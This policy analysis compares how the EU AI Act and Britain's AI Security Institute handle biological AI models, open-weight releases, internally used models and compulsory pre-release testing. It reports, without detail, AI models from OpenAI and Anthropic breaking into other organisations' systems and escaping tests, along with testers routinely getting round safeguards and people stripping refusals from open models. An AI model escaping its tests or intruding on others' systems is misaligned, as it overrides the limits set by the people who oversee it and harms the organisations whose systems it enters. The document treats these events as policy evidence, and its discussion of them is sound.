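The EU's rules miss most biological AI models because these models don't fit the definition the AI Act sets in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute can study any kind of model but can't make a company hand one over. Neither system can do much about a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Biological AI models

ESM3 is one of the best-known biological AI models. Given part of a protein's sequence, some of its three-dimensional shape or a few keywords about its function, it predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) explain that a scientist can then test thousands of designs on a computer in a fraction of the time a laboratory would need.

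Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that a chatbot might help more people carry out an attack, while a biological AI model might also make the attack far worse. Researchers disagree about how much today's biological models add to the risk. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call their ratings subjective and did no experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that such models were unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

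The EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 training operations, and biological AI models need much less.

| Model or threshold | Training operations | Share of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission's guide figure for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from 2023 | about 6 × 10^23 | 6% |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 100% |

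ESM3 would have needed more than nine times as much training compute to reach the EU's threshold. The figure for xTrimoPGLM comes from an older survey, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, so newer models may have come closer.

The two sources on ESM3 disagree about which version the number describes. The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest, and Hopkins to the largest. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, that gives:

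Smallest: 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

Largest: 6 × 98 billion × 771 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10^23

The estimate for the smallest is about 165 times too low. The estimate for the largest is off by a factor of 2.4, which would make sense if the model went through the data more than twice. Hopkins is therefore almost certainly right. This matters because the smallest version is the one that anyone can download, and it probably falls below even the 10^23 figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. (The larger two are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests for safety.)

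### Do they count as general-purpose?

A model can't enter the systemic-risk category unless it is general-purpose, however much computation its training used. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

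Hopkins suggests that protein sequences might count as a language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. That reading seems implausible. The guidelines single out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge and reason", and they mention text and speech.

Her better argument is that the guidelines leave room for a model that fails the language test but "exceptionally" shows significant generality. ESM3 can design proteins, predict their shapes and describe their functions with little retraining. Qureshi and colleagues add that the Act's criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. That would be odd if no biological model could qualify, although the drafters may have been thinking of general models that can also read DNA. But the guidelines exclude models built for chess, weather or "physical systems",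 and a protein model looks more like those than like a chatbot. Qureshi and colleagues would like the Act to cover ESM3 but conclude that it does not meaningfully do so now.

New guidance would help less than Hopkins implies. She wants it so that the AI Office doesn't have to decide model by model. But if a biological model counted as general-purpose and stayed below 10^25 FLOP, its provider would have to supply little more than documentation. The Commission would still have to designate each such model individually to impose the duty to assess and reduce biological risk. Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would solve the problem properly, but EU legislation is slow.

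The EU's rules may reach some of this risk indirectly, through general models that help novices use biological ones. Novices are unlikely to use biological models successfully on their own because they lack the scientific knowledge and programming skills, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that a general model could supply both. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says he expects people to put biology questions to AI agents that run a set of specialised tools and explain the results. The general model's developer would have duties under the Act, and under the Code its testers would presumably have to give the model such tools if a realistic attacker would. Those duties would not reach a trained biologist who uses ESM3 directly, without a general model.

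No definition restricts which models Britain's AI Security Institute can investigate. The institute was recruiting until 6 September 2026 for a researcher to lead work on the capabilities of biological models. The post also covers safeguards, including access controls, monitoring, and limits on what a model can do. The researcher will help choose which models to investigate. The work seems to be at an early stage, though, and developers could ignore the institute's advice.

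### How many biological tools are worrying?

The best public count comes from *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), which the research organisation RAND Europe produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It covers "AI-enabled biological tools", a slightly wider group than biological AI models. The researchers found 1,131 tools across eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They selected 57 of the most advanced and scored each one on its potential for misuse and on how mature and available it was.

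| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

The counts of red and amber tools come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. More than 60 percent of the 13 red tools, or at least eight, are open source.

The researchers rated 13 of 57 tools red, but they picked those 57 because they were advanced, so one quarter can't be taken as the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. The 13 are only about 1 percent of everything the researchers found, though some of the other 1,074 might also have scored red. The ratings are also based on what a tool appears able to do, and Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the worst ones, so a red rating is more a reason to examine a tool closely than proof that it is dangerous.

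Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools it assessed. That is sensible, since a public list would show an attacker where to start. RAND is building an observatory that will update the ratings continuously and share the detailed ones only with governments it trusts. It will also offer developers a calculator for estimating the risk of their own tools.

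Judging by the index, better EU definitions would solve only part of the problem. The 57 advanced tools came from 24 countries, and Zakaria notes that many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. A law written for a few rich companies would be poorly suited to supervising a university laboratory that releases a model with a scientific paper.

### Open-weight models

A recall would achieve little. The company could take down its own download page, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would keep their copy and could cheaply strip its safeguards.

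The EU therefore has the most power over an open-weight model before its release. A company whose model is in the systemic-risk category has to assess the danger first, and if it does so honestly, it would presumably assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals.

Someone who strips the refusals out of a model will probably not have the duties of a systemic-risk provider. Under draft guidelines that the law firm Pinsent Masons described, a person who modified a model took on those duties only if the modification used more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as it took to train ESM3. The AI Office assumed that no existing modification came close. This threshold makes sense for a small business that adapts a chatbot to answer customers' questions, but the rule doesn't cover the modification that matters most for weapons, because removing refusals takes very little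 computation.

Britain's institute shouldn't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model, since it can download one like anybody else, though a licence might restrict some uses. It would also have better access than usual, because with the parameters it can train the model further and examine its internal activity. But if the institute first sees the model on release day, it is too late for the developer to add lasting safeguards.

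The delay that safeguards on closed models provide depends on how far behind open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. There seems to be no published figure for biology.

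If the gap in biology is similar, people can already download models more capable than the ChatGPT Agent of July 2025, to which OpenAI applied strong biological safeguards as a precaution. The Boston trial is somewhat reassuring because models from that summer, without their usual filters, did not clearly help novices finish difficult laboratory work. But that reassurance won't last, because Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, from June 2026, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. With a gap of three to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between September 2026 and January 2027.

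### Developers outside reach

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the EU's Code, but the Act still applies to them if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). She did not name the companies, so it isn't clear whether any were Chinese.

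Enforcing the Act abroad would be harder. Alibaba has business to lose in Europe, but a laboratory that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe could ignore a fine. The Commission could try to stop websites from offering the model to Europeans, but people elsewhere, including anyone planning an attack on Europe, could still download it.

The British institute depends on agreements with developers, and the government won't say which developers have made them. There is no public sign that any Chinese developer has, but the institute can still test Chinese open-weight models after release and warn the government about them.

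This gap may matter more than the number of missing companies suggests, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. Language models from China complied with 94 percent of malicious requests and those from the United States with 8 percent, according to BlueDot Impact (2025). These figures are more than a year old and may not hold for biological requests. But even if the Chinese figure has since halved, an attacker would have little reason to spend hours trying to get past the safeguards of an American model of similar ability.

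### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An internal model may be the company's most capable and have few safeguards, so it could be dangerous if an employee misused it or somebody stole it.

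Lawyers had argued for some time about whether the AI Act covers models that developers use only internally. The argument became urgent when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in its case (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

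The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to those activities. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

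The Commission had made a broader claim in September, when it told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a company must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The two statements are compatible if the duties begin early and the Commission intends to enforce them only after something goes wrong. Soares also reports that, according to Brussels, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May in which its models escaped from a test. If Brussels is right, at least one duty already applied to a testing accident.

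Pistillo argues for a different boundary, because under the Act a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union", with no customer involved. Pistillo would exempt testing before internal use and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but not systems that staff use for other work. In its online guide to the Act, SAIG similarly says the exception for internal processes covers only those with no consequences for third parties.

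Pistillo's reading is plausible, but it has two weaknesses for biological risk. The phrase about own use applies to AI systems, whereas the duty to reduce biological risk applies to providers of general-purpose models. The phrase also says "in the Union", so it might not cover a model used only by staff in California. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is only testing.

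The Commission may try to avoid the question. Stanciuc reported in December that people familiar with its plans had told Bloomberg the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, under which they may continue to develop or use a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine them for breaking that commitment with a model the Act doesn't cover.

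The escape theory applies much better to hacking than to biology. A model that breaks into a company leaves evidence, and the victim can usually recover. But an employee could use an internal model to help make a weapon without anything escaping from a test, and the Commission might learn of it only after an attack. To prevent that, the Commission would need to know what the model can do while it is still internal. California's SB 53 doesn't depend on the escape theory, because it expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models.

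Britain has done better here at least once. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company had decided not to release to the public. No legal definition prevented the test, but Anthropic could have refused, and another company might never mention a secret model.

### Which gaps another system would close

| Gap | Follows from voluntary testing? | Follows from binding rules? | Would remain under either? |
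| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological AI models | Partly: developers can refuse access or ignore advice | Mostly: the definition leaves them out | For small developers abroad, yes |
| Open-weight copies already in circulation | No | No | Yes |
| Companies that won't cooperate | Yes | No | If they have no business in Europe |
| Models used only inside a company | Yes: they can stay secret | Partly: the Act's scope is unclear | If nobody reports them |

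A binding law has to define in advance whom it covers, because a company can't fairly be fined under a rule that might not apply to it. The institute, by contrast, can start testing a new kind of model once it hires someone who understands it. The EU could still close much of its gap in coverage while keeping its rules binding. It could let the Commission designate biological models directly, and it could state that the rules cover internal use, as California has done.

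Neither Britain nor the EU can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Both have to act before the release, when the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the parameters. Britain can only ask developers to do this, while the EU can require a company to show that the risk is acceptable, if the AI Act covers the model and the company cares about the European market.

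## Should Britain make testing compulsory?

The British government currently has no plans to make testing compulsory. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Less than three weeks earlier, a committee of MPs had listed the lack of powers to require such tests among the gaps in Britain's safety rules. The two sides are partly arguing about different laws. Requiring companies to hand over a model for testing would be a small burden on them, and the objections to it are fairly weak. A power to block releases would do more against biological and chemical weapons but would also give companies a much stronger reason to avoid Britain.

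### How the promised law faded

In 2024, before Labour came to power, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, despite agreeing to do so at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

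Labour won that year's election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful AI models. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on those rules shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The plan lapsed while Starmer was still prime minister.

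Even the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing might not have made testing compulsory. Science minister Patrick Vallance told lawmakers that companies' testing agreements might stay voluntary, MLex reported. If they did, a later government would find the institute harder to abolish, but the institute would still need companies to agree to provide their models.

By July 2025 the government's position had changed. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. She replied in a written answer headed *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators. This makes sense for AI in a hospital or a bank, where a regulator already supervises the user, but it is a poor fit for weapons because no regulator supervises the people likely to seek them.

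Pressure for a law grew again in 2026, though not mainly because of biology. In a Lords debate in June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer wanted to put AI principles into statute, but the speech also covered labelling and creative workers' rights. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) linked the renewed urgency in August to AI agents that had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity tests. Sandle reported that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that month that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough.

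Narayan does not seem to have said what would show that voluntary testing was no longer enough. Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and the government still did not change its policy.

### Nobody can stop a dangerous release

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that the institute considered a serious risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan's answer, in Hansard, mentioned the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of the public sector. It also mentioned laws on chemical and biological incidents, and the institute's partnership with AI companies. None of these would let officials keep such a model from the public. (A ban on government purchases would hardly trouble somebody who wanted a weapon.)

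The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British rules, including no power to restrict or halt a release, no legal right of access to models and no independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts, and it proposes a regulator separate from the institute. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so some of the pressure on the government comes from its own side.

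The committee also suggests creating new crimes for misusing models and placing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The new crimes would probably add little here, since developing biological weapons has been a crime in Britain since 1974 and developing chemical weapons since 1996.

The best argument for a power to stop releases is Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June, which went ahead even though the institute had found ways round the model's safeguards. A right of access would have made no difference, because the institute already had access.

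But a regulator would not necessarily have been right to block Fable 5. By late 2025 the institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had examined, so a rule that safeguards must withstand every attempt would have blocked them all. Officials would need to set a threshold for how difficult safeguards must be to bypass.

Britain has no public threshold for weapons-related capabilities. In another answer in Hansard from January, Narayan said that the science department, which then ran the institute, did not set such thresholds. Four other departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, manage those risks and are responsible for defining thresholds for harm. They may have done so in secret, but a regulator could not fairly punish a company for crossing a threshold it had not been told about.

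A fairly simple threshold could bar a highly capable model from sale if an expert needed less than five hours to defeat its biological safeguards. Of the two systems in the institute's published comparison, the one that lasted ten minutes would have failed and the one that lasted more than seven hours would have passed. The five-hour limit is arbitrary, and companies would argue about who counts as an expert. But they could at least prepare for the test, although an equally capable open-weight model would always fail it.

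Narayan's main objection is that Britain can't contain the technology, so it should prepare to withstand attacks instead. When an MP put it to him in July that Britain could not stop the release of American models, he agreed, but replied that it could not stop very capable Chinese models either. He is right that a British order would have little effect on a Chinese model that anyone can download. However, the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so blocking a badly protected closed model would deny attackers its help for that long, provided that the company also holds the model back elsewhere.

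### Enough time to test the finished product

The institute's access to models can be partial, and a law could improve it. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), from the Business and Trade Committee (the same committee under an earlier name), records the July hearing. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member, said there that the institute had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. He also said that it had produced only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed.

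Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both accounts may be right, because testers can run many tests on a model and still not get to check the final version of its filters or have time to work out what a surprising result means.

Parliament could deal with both problems without giving anyone a power to block a model. A company would have to give the institute its model a set number of days before offering it in Britain, and let the institute test the safeguards that customers would get. The 20 business days in the EU's Code seem a sensible starting point. Companies often have good reasons to change filters just before release, so the law would have to allow small changes without restarting the waiting period. Otherwise a company might delay an urgent fix.

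### Who is asking for independent tests?

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*), which is literally true of open-weight models. She also said that AI might speed up access to chemical and biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

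Her speech is weaker support for a British law than it may appear, because she was asking developers to act, and they could do so by inviting private testers. In October, for example, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR about the same access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company can make it withhold some kinds of information, such as customer data. That is a lot of independence for a voluntary arrangement, but a less careful company could choose not to offer it.

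Metreweli compared independent testing of AI with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Regulators in both industries can keep a product off the market, so taking the comparison seriously implies something much closer to what the committee wants.

She also complained that the institute receives only 0.004 percent of what the world spends on AI. The figures behind this are £80 million a year for the institute and more than £2 trillion worldwide:

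£80 million ÷ £2 trillion = 0.00004 = 0.004%

This exaggerates the problem, since much of the £2 trillion presumably pays for chips and data centres that testers don't need. But compulsory testing would give the institute more models to examine, so Parliament would have to increase its funding. The latest Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government's announcement gives no separate figure for testing.

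The institute has not publicly asked for legal powers. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The quoted passages are about humans losing control of AI. They don't mention biological or chemical weapons or call for a law.

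The letter may still matter for biological testing. The directors think that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models has brought self-improving AI much closer. If so, new models will arrive faster, testers will have less time for each one, and biology results will go out of date sooner. A minimum testing period would become more valuable, but also more expensive for companies.

Biosecurity advisers have a somewhat different priority. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience helped produce the index that recommends urgent tests of the riskiest biological tools, and a law written for frontier companies would not cover most of those tools. In 2024 the centre also called for a British system for reporting AI incidents, another of the committee's ten gaps. For biological weapons, such a system might be a better first step than compulsory testing, especially if companies had to report foiled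 plots, which the EU's deadlines do not cover. It would cost little, and officials would learn what real attackers try to do with models.

### Would companies leave Britain?

Reynolds argues that frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to slow it. If Britain acted alone, it might lose access to foreign models, including ones it needs to defend itself. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that British organisations increasingly get their most advanced AI through foreign subscriptions and cloud services, so losing access could affect many industries.

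Britain produces a little over 3 percent of the world's economic output, and the EU produces roughly a sixth. Britain therefore has less leverage, but how much it needs depends on what the law requires.

Suppose a company earns $30 billion a year, including $1.2 billion (4 percent) from Britain. It releases five models a year, and each one raises its revenue by a tenth. British testing costs it $10 million per model in staff time, a deliberately high guess.

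| What the law requires | Cost to the company per year | Share of British revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing alongside other preparations, with no delay | $50 million | 4% |
| The same, with a month's delay in Britain | $100 million | 8% |
| The same, with a month's delay worldwide | $1.3 billion | 108% |

The company would reluctantly comply with the first two rules, but it would do better to leave under the third. These numbers are invented, and they omit two risks that might worry a company more than the direct cost. A rival could win its customers during the delay, and other countries might copy the British law. If twenty governments each wanted a month with the model, one after another, the total delay would be a serious problem even if each government's request was reasonable.

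Reynolds's argument is therefore good against a law that tries to slow development, but not very good against a right to test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already give the institute models voluntarily, and they have accepted more paperwork in the EU without leaving. Britain could start by requiring companies to send the institute a copy of the Model Report that they already prepare for the AI Office. A company is very unlikely to give up $1.2 billion a year to avoid sending a report it has already written.

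Unfortunately, the third rule would also be the most effective against an attack planned abroad, because a ban in Britain alone has the same weakness as an EU recall. A cheaper rule could still help indirectly if companies strengthened their filters for all customers.

The US government may be a bigger danger to British access than the companies are. It might treat a British testing law as an attack on American firms and restrict exports in response. Keeping testing voluntary may make such restrictions less likely, but it doesn't prevent them, since the US cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when Britain had no such law.

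### Would the institute lose the companies' trust?

Narayan's best argument is that the present system works better than anything other countries have tried. He told the committee in July that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States was getting models before release because of a law. Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He put this down to "capability, not statute". He did not rule out a law, but wanted evidence that it would produce a better result.

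That was a strong argument in July, but it has been weaker since the autumn, when the institute's capability did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous". The EU has not yet provided a better example, though, since the Commission has apparently never used its power to test a model.

Those who want to keep testing voluntary also fear that companies would be less frank with the institute if it became a regulator. The committee seems to take this fear seriously, since it says voluntary cooperation must be "protected and strengthened". A separate regulator would let the institute remain a research body that helps companies fix their models.

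Whether this would work depends on how much the institute tells the regulator. Suppose the institute gets past the biological filters on a new model from Tarn, the invented company. If it has to pass on every finding, Tarn will treat the institute's testers as investigators, and having two bodies will achieve very little. If it may never pass anything on, the regulator will have to believe Tarn or hire its own security-cleared virologists, who are scarce.

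A better rule would be for the institute to tell Tarn first and inform the regulator only if Tarn wanted to release the model without fixing a serious weakness. Tarn would lose only the freedom to ignore the testers, and it would have a good reason to be open with them, since they could help it fix the problem before anyone else got involved. Some engineers would still be more careful about what they said, but OpenAI's weekly meetings with the institute in 2025 were mostly about finding and repairing weaknesses, and this rule would not affect that work.

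British aviation has a similar division. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules. Investigators can protect what witnesses tell them and still publish their recommendations. But plane crashes are public knowledge, whereas perhaps only Tarn and the institute would know about a failed biology test, so an AI regulator would depend on the institute to tell it that something was wrong much more than the aviation regulator depends on crash investigators.

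Secret information would make this harder. If the institute considered an answer dangerous because of intelligence about an earlier plot, the regulator's staff would need clearance to understand why. Tarn might also have to challenge an order in court without being allowed to see all the evidence. British courts have procedures for this, but they are slow and would probably be little help to a company planning to launch the following week.

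A separate regulator would at least give Parliament someone to question. In September the committee complained that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date it was eventually offered fell in a parliamentary recess, according to a letter published by UK Parliament. Such a delay is annoying from a research institute, but it would be unacceptable from a body that could order a company to stop selling its product.

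### Waiting for the G20

Burnham would rather have an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for the compact. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and another includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

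An agreement of this kind would answer Reynolds's objection better than any British law could. The United States, China and the EU are all in the G20, so a developer could not avoid the rules by leaving one small market. But the G20 works by consensus and its agreements are not legally binding. The White House delayed British testing only this autumn, and it seems unlikely to promise now to let foreign experts check American models. The agreement might only ask companies to do what the more careful ones already do.

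It would also take time. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham has accepted that the world can't wait until then to act. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, and at that pace it would release four or five more versions before the summit.

The committee also wants an international convention and is collecting evidence on how Britain could help secure one. It disagrees with the government mostly about whether to legislate in the meantime. A narrow law covering access, testing time and incident reports would not hinder a compact, and Parliament could wait to add the power to block releases until other countries were ready to act together. Even a narrow bill would probably take most of 2027 to draft and pass. If ministers wait for the summit before starting, the institute is unlikely to have a legal right to test anything before late 2028.

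## Do European advisers think the binding rules work?

Many European advisers think the EU's rules for the most capable models are a good start but leave companies too much freedom. Companies have mostly complained that the Code of Practice goes further than the AI Act. Nobody on either side has shown that the rules have made a model safer or less useful in biology. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026, so people still argue mainly about what the rules should require.

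### What the drafters wanted

Two of the nine independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter came from the British institute. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) identifies them as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who co-founded the institute, and Alexander Zacherl, an early member. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which now works for the Commission's CBRN consortium, so he has a stake in the rules. Rajkumar and Zacherl's experience may help explain why the Code includes so much of what British testers want, such as weeks of testing time and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

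The first draft of the Code listed six systemic risks, and the final version has four that every company must assess. The appendix, reproduced online in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), bases the choice on the nature and sources of each risk and on international approaches. The kind of risk it describes grows as models become more capable, can outpace any response, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people do enormous damage. A biological attack fits this description very well, and a chemical attack less well because a chemical doesn't spread from person to person.

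A fixed list also stops companies from choosing only the risks they want to study. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, pointed out in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Anthropic's policy at the time did not address manipulation and Meta's left out loss of control. The list probably changed less for biological weapons, which several large developers already prioritized.

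The drafters' working principles suggest why they left thresholds to companies. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the best ways to make these models safe were still an "evolving challenge". They wanted the AI Office to be able to update the rules quickly and companies to be free to use better methods they found. That draft still contained "key performance indicators", concrete measures of whether a company had kept a commitment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and sharpened the reporting duties. This made the Code simpler but gave the AI Office fewer fixed measures for judging a company's compliance.

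When the Code came out in July 2025, the drafters called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". In the same statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they said its success depended on the Commission. They wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The unit had about 40 in 2026.

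Campos was more specific and guessed that companies would have to fulfil roughly three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. That date has passed, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right because most of the evidence is in reports that only the AI Office sees.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

*GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, criticises the Code for letting companies treat some systemic risks as "acceptable". Some risk has to be acceptable unless the EU bans these models altogether, but it is harder to decide who should set the limit.

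Papadatos thinks regulators should eventually set limits on acceptable risk, as they do in aviation. The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. But he concedes that regulators can't easily set such limits for AI yet. Aviation engineers have records from millions of flights, and nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

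Campos defends the Code's approach of setting goals and letting companies choose how to reach them. He argues that a company can game a single required test more easily than a general duty to keep the risk acceptable. He also values the duty to estimate risk. A company might have to tell the AI Office, for example, that the chance of someone using its model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1 and 10 percent. Governments would then at least know what the company was tolerating. (The Code also accepts estimates in words, which would tell them much less.)

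Even honest estimates would leave a problem that no company can solve alone. Suppose ten companies each decide that a 1 percent chance of such an attack per year is acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096, or almost 10 percent a year

Every company would have stayed within its own limit, but few governments would accept the total. The real total might be lower, since the same attacker could have used any of several models. Still, the possibility of an unacceptable total is a good reason for somebody to set a common limit.

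Defenders of the Code reply that it requires a company to set its limits in advance, which, as CSET noted, makes them harder to move when a release is near. Campos gives an example from before the Code, saying that Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had changed its mind about the risk, but Campos suspects it also wasn't ready to meet the old standard.

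Under the Code, Anthropic would have had to explain such a change to the AI Office and still protect the model against insiders. The Code would have helped in this case because it sets a minimum standard for protecting models from theft, but it has no comparable standard for how much biological help a model may give.

### Outside testers and late reports

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, some of them specialists in CBRN risk, about 27 ways of reducing these risks. The experts rated independent audits before release among the best. Some in the industry wanted the Code to make outside testing voluntary, arguing that the AI Act allows either internal or external tests.

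The final Code kept the requirement for outside testing, with exceptions. ALLAI sees potential loopholes in it. Torchio and Goodger (2025) are less worried about the exception for models that are "similarly safe" to an earlier one. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper from the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, they expect companies will want to present each new model as different, so outside testing may become normal anyway.

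That seems optimistic for biology, since a company can advertise a model as much better at programming and still claim the exemption for biological risk.

Torchio and Goodger worry more about timing. The AI Office may receive the full Model Report only when the public gets the model, and by then it may be too late to deal with a new danger. They want companies to send an interim report before release, which would matter most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

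The drafters may not have been free to go that far. They mentioned "challenging legal constraints", and Papadatos notes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. But signatories already promise to finish their Framework at least two weeks before release. Promising to send a short report on biological risk at the same time would be a fairly small addition, and companies that had tested properly would already have most of the material.

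### Learning about an incident from a blog

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported.

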